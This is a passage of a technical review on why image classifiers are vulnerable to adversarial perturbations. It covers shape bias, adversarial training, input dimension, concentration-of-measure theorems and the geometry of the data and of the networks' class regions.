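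One objection is that stylised training may not teach networks to use an object's overall shape. Lu and colleagues tested this with pictures in which parts of a scene, such as a forest or a city, form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden object in 8.7% of pictures, a network trained on stylised pictures in 14.3%, and the infant-like network with the highest shape bias in 36.2%.

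The infant-like networks are therefore a better test of whether relying on shape protects a network from attacks. Lu and colleagues trained three versions, and those that relied more on shape withstood attacks better. But the versions also differed in how long they saw blurred and low-contrast pictures, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from relying on shape and how much from ignoring faint patterns.

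Some large pretrained models rely on shape much more than older CNNs do, so they provide another test. CLIP came close to human performance when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, yet Nie and colleagues could sharply change its internal representation with a perturbation of 1/255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar often made two vision-language models describe the wrong object with perturbations no larger than 4/255. Both attacks used the models' gradients. Neither study compared models with different shape biases, so a preference for shape may still help somewhat, but it clearly isn't enough to make a model robust.

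### Adversarial training increases the use of shape

Making a network robust also changes its cues. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) adversarially trained three CNNs and then measured their shape bias on the usual cue-conflict pictures. For the training, they used projected gradient descent with an l2 budget of 3, which allows an average change of about 2/255 per value.

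| Network | Shape bias, ordinary | Shape bias, adversarially trained | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 0.2% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 0.4% | 36.1% |

The training images were photographs that kept their normal textures. Shape bias likely increased because an attack within the allowed perturbation size can disguise a faint surface pattern but not a strong contour, so contours become the more reliable cue. If so, robustness and shape bias rise together because the same training produces both.

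Other tests also suggest that adversarially trained networks use shape more. Chen and colleagues took pictures that both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and shuffled the parts to destroy the overall shape. The ordinary network still classified 58.0% correctly and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. When only silhouettes remained, the ordinary network scored 4.0% and the adversarially trained one 22.3%. However, Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of adversarial training on shape preference when they tested shape and texture in separate pictures, so the size of the change depends on the test.

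Two further networks were trained with AdvProp, which uses a mixture of normal and adversarial pictures. They still favoured texture, with shape biases of 31.8% and 36.9%, but scored 69.0% and 73.6% under attack. These attack scores are probably too high, because the attack took only seven steps and both networks scored about twice as well as the fully adversarially trained ResNet-50 while losing no accuracy on normal pictures. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack would be a better test. If the scores are right, a network can be very robust without relying mainly on shape.

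Chen and colleagues found changes inside the networks that only partly fit the frequency explanation. Adversarial training made the filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother on average, which helps block pixel-to-pixel variation. ResNet-50's filters became slightly less smooth by their measure, although its robustness improved the most. Individual units in the adversarially trained networks also tended to respond to simple colours and textures instead of whole objects, so the networks' bias towards shape doesn't come from units that each detect a particular shape.

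## Why high input dimension could make small changes decisive

Training networks to use coarse detail or shape has given them little protection against attacks, so part of the cause may be something all image classifiers share. One candidate is the size of the input, since an attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph at once. The simplest explanation based on input size assumes only that a network is roughly linear near each picture. More ambitious explanations rely on strong assumptions about how pictures are distributed, without assuming anything about the network.

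### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a picture by a weight and adds the products. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each entry by at most ε can raise the output most by changing every entry by the full ε, with the same sign as its weight. The output then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of entries. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by only about εm√n.

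For a photograph, if ε = 1/255 and the weights have size 0.01, an aligned perturbation moves the output by about 5.9 and a random one by about 0.015. If the output is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, a shift of 5.9 turns 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other.

In practice, weights are usually smaller when the number of inputs, n, is larger. Training normally starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, because larger weights would make the signal grow from layer to layer and smaller ones would make it shrink. The table compares fixed weights with weights of exactly 1/√n.

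| Picture width | Size of each weight | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 224 pixels | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.015 |
| 32 pixels | 1/√n | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 224 pixels | 1/√n | 1.5 | 0.004 |

The effect of an aligned perturbation still grows with the size of the picture, but in proportion to √n instead of n, and the effect of a random one no longer grows. Either way, the aligned perturbation has √n times as much effect as the random one, or 388 times as much for the larger picture. This explains why networks can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny perturbation chosen to mislead them. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the two kinds of robustness differ for linear and quadratic classifiers.

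Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. They attributed the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks to units designed to be easy to train. Training on digits with random changes to each pixel gave little protection, as the argument implies. A network trained this way misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

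### Gradients that grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the shrinking-weights argument to deep networks. For a small l∞ budget ε, an attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. They proved that in untrained networks, both convolutional and fully connected, this sum grows as the square root of the input dimension n. More layers or connections create more paths from each pixel to the output, but the smaller starting weights cancel this effect exactly.

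Training changes the weights, so the theorem may not hold for a trained network. To test whether it does, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide by copying pixels, and trained similarly designed CNNs on each size. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew as √n, and the networks trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable to changes of about 0.2/255 per entry. Copying pixels adds no information and doesn't make the objects harder to recognise, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the networks.

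Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and, when strong enough, nearly removed it, though ordinary accuracy began to fall at about that point. The networks then behaved as if they had shrunk the pictures back to 32 pixels before classifying them. With real photographs 256 pixels wide, adversarially trained networks did better on the full pictures than on shrunken copies, so high resolution isn't a handicap in itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the data may be "the wrong culprit", and that the fault lies in networks whose gradients can grow too freely.

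### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected to the linear argument. A perturbation's effect on the output may grow in proportion to n, but the effect of the picture itself may too, in which case their ratio stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and at 200 × 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an l2 change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 of the brightness range per pixel in both cases. The attack was no less visible in the large pictures, although they had 51 times as many pixels.

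This seems to contradict the results for enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures because the classifiers had learned different kinds of weights. The digit classifiers' weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, so they lined up with the digits, and the digits' own effect on the output grew with n. Random weights line up with no picture in particular, so as n grows, the output for an ordinary picture stays about the same size while the effect of a perturbation aligned with them increases. Gradients were much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect that trained networks partly return to behaving as they would with random weights away from their training pictures.

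Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture had 10,000 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Changing its answer required lightening a black right half past mid-grey, at which point a person would also hesitate about the class. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial images.

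Their own explanation starts from the fact that pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The first is close to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second is unrelated to the class and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only the first number has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical picture. A classifier that adds 100 times the second number to the first gives the same answers, because the extra term is usually about 0.1 and almost never reaches 1. But the extra term tilts the boundary until it is nearly parallel to the direction in which the pictures vary most, so an attacker can change the answer from cat to dog by moving the second number by about 0.01.

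When there are thousands of directions, random noise rarely reveals the tilt, because little of the noise falls in the one that matters. Test accuracy doesn't reveal it either. In an example by Tanay and Griffin with the same thousandfold difference in spread, tilting a boundary from 9° to 81° changed only 0.2% of the classifications.

A classifier's boundary can tilt when the classifier fits chance features of its training pictures. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers with little penalty on large weights overfitted in this way and were the easiest to fool. With a heavy penalty, the boundary moved to the midpoint between the average pictures of the two classes. Some tilt can improve accuracy, so some adversarial examples can't be avoided without losing accuracy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by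 removing the tilt.

Boundary tilting could also produce the pattern that the frequency explanation describes. In photographs, most directions of low variance are combinations of fine waves, so a boundary that tilts along them would be vulnerable to fine-grained changes. Tanay and Griffin noted that the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda was mostly high-frequency, whereas those for linear digit classifiers were coarse and looked like a blend of the two digits. In the frequency explanation, networks use fine detail because it predicts the label, but with a tilted boundary, a network could depend on fine detail that predicts almost nothing. However, the mathematics of tilting covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin didn't show that deep networks learn tilted boundaries.

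### Almost every point near the middle

The remaining explanations rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial volume. For example, suppose each of a picture's 150,528 entries is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The average brightness is then nearly always very close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.19/255. If a classifier labels a picture "bright" when its average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, an attacker can reverse its answer for 99.7% of the pictures by changing every entry by less than 0.6/255. The attack works because nearly all the pictures lie close to the dividing line, not because the classifier has a flaw that better training could remove.

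Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data whose geometry they knew exactly. Each data point was a list of 500 numbers. The points of one class were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and those of the other over a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

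Projected gradient descent nevertheless found errors everywhere. After each step, it returned the point to its own sphere, so the altered point still belonged to its original class. The nearest error it found was on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The errors lay on the same sphere as the data, so this vulnerability, unlike the kind described by boundary tilting, doesn't depend on leaving the region that real examples occupy.

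This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near any equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point is typically just 0.045 above or below the equator. Now suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of the sphere. Those errors would be as far as possible from the other points if they all lay in a cap around one pole. But so little of the surface is near the pole that a cap covering 1% of the sphere must extend to within about 0.10 of the equator, where most of the other points are.

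Gilmer and colleagues derived a bound from this. If a classifier makes errors on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles it. With 150,528 dimensions, both limits would be about 17 times smaller.

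They trained 60 networks, using three designs and five amounts of training data. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the bound allows. On this dataset, the networks' few errors are therefore enough to explain their vulnerability.

The bound doesn't limit a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the three designs achieved this after training on 50 million points. Its boundary was always an ellipsoid, which could fit between the two spheres. When it was trained on only a million points, more than half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point is spread over all the axes, so the mistakes average out, but an attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards a faulty axis. On real digits, Gilmer and colleagues found that a 1% error rate was compatible with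 much larger distances to the nearest error than an ordinary CNN had, so the bound did not explain that network's vulnerability.

### Pictures in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for a space that looks more like real images. If every entry lies between 0 and 1, all possible pictures together form a cube with one dimension per entry. Take any region that covers at least half of this cube, whatever its shape, and add every picture within an l2 distance of 1. The enlarged region covers at least 99.4% of the cube. The proof works by converting the cube into a space where mathematicians already knew how fast regions grow:

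1. Replace each entry by a number z from a bell curve, chosen so that the entry equals Φ(z), the share of the curve below z. Evenly spread pictures become points in a bell-shaped cloud, and a region that held half of the pictures holds half of the cloud.
2. Among all regions that hold half of the cloud, one with a flat boundary through the centre grows the least when everything within a distance t joins it. It grows to a share of Φ(t), so every other region grows to at least that.
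3. Convert the points back into pictures. The curve Φ never rises more steeply than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so a move of length t in the cloud becomes a move of at most 0.4t in the cube.
4. An l2 distance of 1 in the cube therefore allows at least t = √(2π), or about 2.5, and Φ(2.5) is about 99.4%.

Suppose ten classes each take up a tenth of the cube and pictures are spread evenly. The other nine classes then cover 90% of it, and by the same calculation an l2 change of 1 is enough to move at least 99.9% of all pictures into another class. This holds for any way of dividing up the cube. The required change doesn't depend on n, but it becomes fainter as n grows because it is spread over more entries. It averages 4.6/255 per entry for a 32-pixel picture and 0.66/255, less than one grey level, for a 224-pixel picture.

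That average can be misleading if, for example, a classifier depends only on whether a single entry exceeds 0.5. The attacker then has to put the whole change into that entry, moving it by up to half the brightness range, and an l∞ budget of 4/255 would rarely be enough. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is weak for l∞ attacks, since with this budget it guarantees only that a set filling half of the cube grows to at least 51.6% of it. The theorem therefore limits the total size of the change but doesn't show that the change would be invisible.

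The theorem also depends heavily on how widely pictures are spread. It multiplies its limit on the share of safe pictures by the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. If a class avoids the darkest tenth of the brightness range in every entry, this factor has more than 6,800 digits for a 224-pixel picture, and the guarantee disappears. In that case, the argument could be saved by applying it again inside the smaller cube, but there is no such easy fix when pictures are concentrated in a more complicated way.

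Shafahi and colleagues use the same factor to explain why higher resolution doesn't necessarily make pictures easier to attack. They proved that if every pixel of a digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, fooling the best possible classifier takes b times the l2 change, so the change per pixel stays the same. In their experiments, ordinary networks were much more vulnerable on enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the prediction closely. This agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found for enlarged photographs.

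The variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Digits are simple strokes on an empty background, so they occupy a much smaller part of the cube of possible images.

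### What the data must be like

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that pictures come from a smooth generator, rather than that they fill the cube. The generator is a function that turns a list of d random numbers from a bell curve into a picture. Smooth means that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the picture. The argument then depends on d instead of the number of pixels.

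If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, a change of size 2L is enough to alter any classifier's answer for at least 80% of pictures, provided no class contains more than half of them. With suitable scaling, a typical picture has an l2 norm of about √d. For L = 1, the change is then 20% of the picture's norm when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial perturbations. This could explain why attacks carry over from one network to another, without assuming that the networks have similar architectures or training.

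They also calculated how much robustness their theorem would allow on CIFAR-10, using a generator with d = 100. For at least a quarter of pictures, a change of no more than 10% of the picture's norm must be enough to move it into another class. The networks they tested could be fooled by changes of about 0.02% of the norm, or 0.2% after adversarial training. The theorem would therefore allow networks hundreds of times more robust than ordinary ones. Even if its assumptions hold, it explains why perfect robustness is impossible but not why existing networks are so fragile.

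Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, make a more general assumption about the data and add one about the classifier. The data may have any concentrated distribution, meaning that nearly all of the probability lies close to any set containing at least half of it. The classifier must get a fixed share of pictures wrong, such as 1%. They show that two small changes are then enough to move almost any picture into the error region. If one small change could move only half of the pictures or fewer, nearly all pictures would be close to the ones it could not move, including some that the classifier gets wrong. But any picture close to an error can be moved into the error region by a small change, so this is a contradiction. One small change is therefore enough for more than half of the pictures, and almost all the rest are a small change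 away from one of these.

The general proof covers the spheres, the cube, and any distribution whose entries are independent. If the entries are independent and the error rate is 1%, an attacker who can change entries by any amount needs to alter fewer than 1,200 of the 150,528 to reach an error from 99% of pictures. The general proof gives less precise limits than the separate proofs, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether photographs are concentrated.

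| Assumption about the data | Must the classifier make errors? | Change that is enough for most points |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 | Yes | A few times 1/√n |
| Spread evenly through a cube | No | About 1, whatever n is |
| Made by a smooth generator from d random numbers | No | About 2/√d of a typical picture's norm |
| Any concentrated distribution | Yes | Depends on the distribution |

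All of these theorems prove that adversarial examples exist, but not that an attacker can find them. Shafahi and colleagues mention the difficulty of the search as one reason a classifier might remain safe in practice. For some of these distributions, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find adversarial examples in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with n.

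### The same theorems applied to people

These theorems apply to any rule that gives each picture a label, including a CNN, a transformer and the way a person names pictures. They don't involve texture, spatial frequency or convolution. If photographs filled the cube evenly, or came from a smooth generator with a very large d, small changes would alter people's answers as well. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't predict the difference between people and networks that the frequency explanation is about.

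For the theorems that require errors, the prediction about people depends on how an error is defined. If the correct label is whatever people see, people make no errors by definition, and the theorems imply nothing about them. If the correct label is the object that was in front of the camera, people sometimes make errors, and if the data are concentrated, most photographs would then lie close to one that a person would misname.

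People can also say that they don't recognise anything, which most classifiers can't do. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a "don't know" answer weakens their result, because the named classes may then occupy only a tiny part of the cube. An attacker might still make a picture unrecognisable with a small change, but not necessarily turn a cat into a dog.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions. They see no conflict between their theorem and human robustness at d = 100, where the change that the theorem guarantees is still large, but they expect one if more complex pictures need a much larger d. If people do withstand small changes to such pictures, the theorem's assumptions must be false for those pictures, so the theorem can't explain why networks fail on them.

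## Whether real images and networks fit the geometric explanation

The theorems about spheres and cubes apply to pictures that are spread widely through the space of possible inputs, but photographs are not spread out this way. Random pixel values look like static, and the chance that they form anything like a cat is negligible. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image collections. This is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can change and still resemble others in the collection. Three methods gave values between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 entries. For ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, the highest estimate was 29 at 64 pixels wide and 31 at 320, although the larger pictures have 25 times as many entries.

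### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what properties the data must have for a robust classifier to exist. A class is localised if nearly all of its pictures lie in a region with a volume of at most C·e^(−an), where n is the number of entries and C and a are positive constants. They call this "concentration", which is different from concentration of measure.

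They proved that if a classifier withstands l2 changes of size ε on most pictures, at least one class must be localised, meaning that most of its pictures lie in a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. A picture is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, so a classifier can be robust only if most pictures lie that deep. In many dimensions, hardly any of a region's volume is that far from its boundary. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1, for example, the points more than 0.01 from every face make up 0.98^3,072 of the volume, or about 10⁻²⁷.

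Localisation alone isn't enough, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required separation, meaning that few of a class's pictures lie within 2ε of another class's region. When both conditions hold, a classifier can give each region's label to everything within ε of it. It can then fail only on pictures that lie outside their own class's region or within 2ε of another's.

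In one of their examples, all of one class lies within 0.1 of a point P on a sphere of radius 1, and the other class spreads evenly over the rest. The spherical version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing here, because it multiplies by the highest density, and the density of the first class rises without limit towards P. A flat boundary 0.1 from P separates the classes, but a tenth of the first class lies within 0.01 of that boundary. Moving the boundary outwards would protect those points too and misclassify very little of the other class, because in many dimensions nearly all of that class lies far away, near the equator.

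Pal and colleagues take human vision as a sign that natural images are localised, since people can still recognise images after small changes. But their proof shows only that a robust classifier exists. It gives no general method for finding one, and ordinary training may produce a fragile classifier that fits the same images.

### Directions that the training pictures leave open

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, had already argued that adversarial examples arise from the geometry of the space around the data. They treat each class as a curved surface, or manifold, with k dimensions in a space of d dimensions. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. If photographs with 3,072 pixel values lie on a 20-dimensional surface, the codimension is 3,052. A network can classify every point on the surface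 correctly and still make errors just off it. To be robust, it must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface.

Even if adversarial training made the network correct everywhere within ε of every training picture, those regions would cover almost none of this tube. Nearly all of the tube's volume lies almost ε away from the surface, and a point that far out is within ε of a training picture only if it is almost directly above that picture. For N training pictures, the covered share of the tube is at most about N · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k/V, where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface. With k = 20, d = 3,072 and 50,000 pictures, this is less than 10⁻²², even if the surface is as small as a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length ε.

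Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of codimension on artificial data. They placed two circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in a plane. As they added coordinates, all set to zero, ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool. In another test, the classes were two flat squares a distance of 2 apart. Adversarially trained networks could still be fooled by changes no larger than those used in their training, and smaller changes were enough as the codimension rose.

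A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point, was perfectly robust on the flat squares at every codimension. Moving a point along an unused direction adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest training point doesn't change. High codimension therefore helps an attacker only if the classifier responds to the unused directions. However, an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers did succeed on handwritten digits, although the altered digits began to look like the wrong class.

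Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that most perturbations of the circle data were nearly at right angles to the circles. In codimension 10, 97% were within 10° of a right angle. In codimension 500, 93% were, but this means little because more than 99% of random directions would also fall within that range.

A network can respond to coordinates that are always zero in the training data. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so weights on those coordinates keep their random starting values. Haldar and colleagues attribute this kind of vulnerability to large starting weights and unfinished training. They also proved that two-layer networks can be vulnerable whatever their starting weights, provided that each cluster of training data has a small random offset in the unused directions. Fully trained weights are then weighted sums of the training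 pictures, including the offsets. As the codimension grows, the l∞ change that an attacker needs in those directions shrinks towards zero.

Researchers tested the geometric explanation on real digits by surrounding each picture with a border of uniform grey, which carries no information. The wider the border, the smaller the l2 change needed to fool a CNN, until the required size levelled off. They also found photographs of dogs and churches easier to attack at higher resolution, but that test used l∞ budgets. A fixed l∞ budget allows a larger l2 change in a picture with more pixels, so some increase in vulnerability was likely in any case.

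### Attacks at higher resolution

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested both the theorems' assumptions and the effect of resolution. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that networks had to match to one of 10 image generators. They shrank the images in each collection to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures under each of four conditions: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal. This produced 192 networks.

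To measure localisation, the researchers fitted a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with the main directions in which those pictures vary. They then calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of entries in a picture. The geometric mean of the box's sides is e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube of all possible pictures. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels wide and 2.91 at 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Fitting the box requires more pictures than entries, so the researchers created up to 100 altered copies of each photograph and used pictures no wider than 96 pixels. Copies of one photograph resemble each other, which may make the classes look more localised than they are.

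With these values, the cube theorem by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. It concerns the probability that a network misclassifies a picture either as it stands or after a mean squared change of γ per entry. This probability is at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where U is the highest density of the class. If the class lies inside a box of volume e^(−λn), U is at least e^(λn), and the bound is below zero unless γ exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80, this would take a root-mean-square change of half the brightness range. Typical attacks in the study needed 0.1% to 1% of the range.

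The networks nevertheless became easier to fool at higher resolution, at least in one sense. The table shows how large a change was enough to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The changes are given as root-mean-square values and l2 lengths, converted from the reported mean squared errors.

| Collection | Change per entry, 64 pixels | Change per entry, 400 pixels | l2 length, 64 pixels | l2 length, 400 pixels |
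|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The mean squared error fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 22-fold for image generators, but the number of entries rose 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000. The squared l2 length of a perturbation is its mean squared error multiplied by its number of entries, so the l2 length grew by factors of about 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3. Attacks became easier in the sense that each pixel had to change less, which makes the perturbation fainter, but they did not need a smaller total change.

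If the perturbation had needed the same strength per pixel at every resolution, its l2 length would have grown 6.25-fold, in proportion to the picture's width. Shafahi and colleagues proved that this happens with enlarged digits and the best possible classifier, whereas the length stays constant in their cube theorem. The measured growth lies between these two cases, but some individual networks did worse than either. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to recognise image generators, the perturbation's mean squared error fell 132-fold, so even its l2 length nearly halved.

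Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the cube theorem to attacks that target a particular wrong class. They proved that the extra change these attacks need becomes negligible as n grows, and the measurements partly fit this result. For seeds, targeting a class multiplied the mean squared error by 3.8 on average at 64 pixels and by 2.3 at 400. For image generators, the factor was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

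But higher resolution adds finer detail as well as more entries. A picture 64 pixels wide can hold at most 32 cycles along a row, and one 400 pixels wide can hold 200. Networks trained on the larger pictures could therefore learn finer patterns, which an attacker could alter. The results for CLIP suggest that this matters. The researchers resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before it reached CLIP's image encoder, so the encoder's input stayed the same size. Yet the mean squared error needed to fool the undefended CLIP model on food fell 6.5-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. The frequency explanation and the geometric one both predict that larger pictures are easier to attack, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, real images or the networks.

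### Everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied networks' perceptual manifolds. A network's perceptual manifold for "cat" is the set of all inputs it classifies as a cat with probability above 0.9, whatever they look like to people. The researchers sampled this set with searches that followed the gradient, as an attack does, but started from random pixel values and had no perturbation budget. Each search stopped as soon as it reached the set.

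The main measure of dimension was the participation ratio, (Σvⱼ)²/Σvⱼ², where vⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. The ratio is 3 if the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, and about 1 if almost all the variance is in one direction. For an ordinary CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10, and another estimate of their dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring pictures, was about 20. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's was above 135,000, even when the "class" was a meaningless string of letters.

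Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every possible picture. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions in a space of D. If its centre and a picture are both random points in the cube, the expected squared distance between the picture and the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by a mean square of 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d of the directions, so it can't close the gap there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the picture is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches R of the way. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid but only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

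The other term depends on the ellipsoid's size. For d = 3,060, it is about 7 if R is 20 and about 466 if R is 1, so a small ellipsoid is far from most pictures however many dimensions it has. In the researchers' simulation, which used radii from 6 to 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose. Even 50 is far more than the usual attack on CIFAR-10 allows, since an l∞ budget of 8/255 limits the squared l2 length to about 3. The ellipsoid model shows how extra dimensions can bring a large set closer, but it doesn't account for perturbations as small as those in real attacks.

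Their main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. In the more robust networks, the participation ratio was lower, down to about 250 in the most robust, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach the manifold. Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. In one of the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses. The samples from ordinary networks also had flat spectra, while in those from more robust networks power fell with frequency, more as it does in photographs.

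### Why the starting point matters

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on where the search begins. The researchers used a million samples for CIFAR-10. Random pixel values vary equally in every direction, so a million samples of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063. An ordinary network will classify noise as a cat after only a slight change to the pixels, so the samples remain almost pure noise and keep its high dimension. If the search began with photographs that the network already classified as cats with over 90% confidence, it would stop at once, and the estimate would be about 10.

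The estimate therefore partly measures how far the search has to move, which is itself a form of robustness. A robust network requires larger changes, which give the samples more in common and lower their dimension, so the method itself creates some of the correlation between low dimension and robustness. The 90% threshold may strengthen this correlation because it is much harder for robust networks to reach. They are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident.

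The comparison with people is also uneven, because the network's set contains every input it confidently calls a cat, while the human set contains only photographs of cats. People still recognise a cat when any pixel changes slightly, so the full set of pictures they would call cats extends in all 3,072 directions. A fair comparison would have to sample that whole set, including sketches and noisy photographs. People don't see cats in static, so the difference would probably still be large.

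Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured dimension with random flat slices through pixel space. Each slice passed through a training picture from another class, and they searched it for an input that the network assigned to the target class. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a slice with s dimensions normally meets a flat set only if that set has at least 3,072 − s dimensions. For an ordinary CNN on CIFAR-10, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to find such an input, so the sets of inputs assigned to a class had more than 3,000 dimensions. The high dimension is therefore not just a result of starting from noise.

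However, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional sets coped better with random noise and common kinds of picture damage, so low dimension can't be a general sign of robustness. Training on more pictures also raised the dimension. Both studies may still be right, because Fort and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks, and their method measures how easily a random slice meets a set, not how the samples vary.

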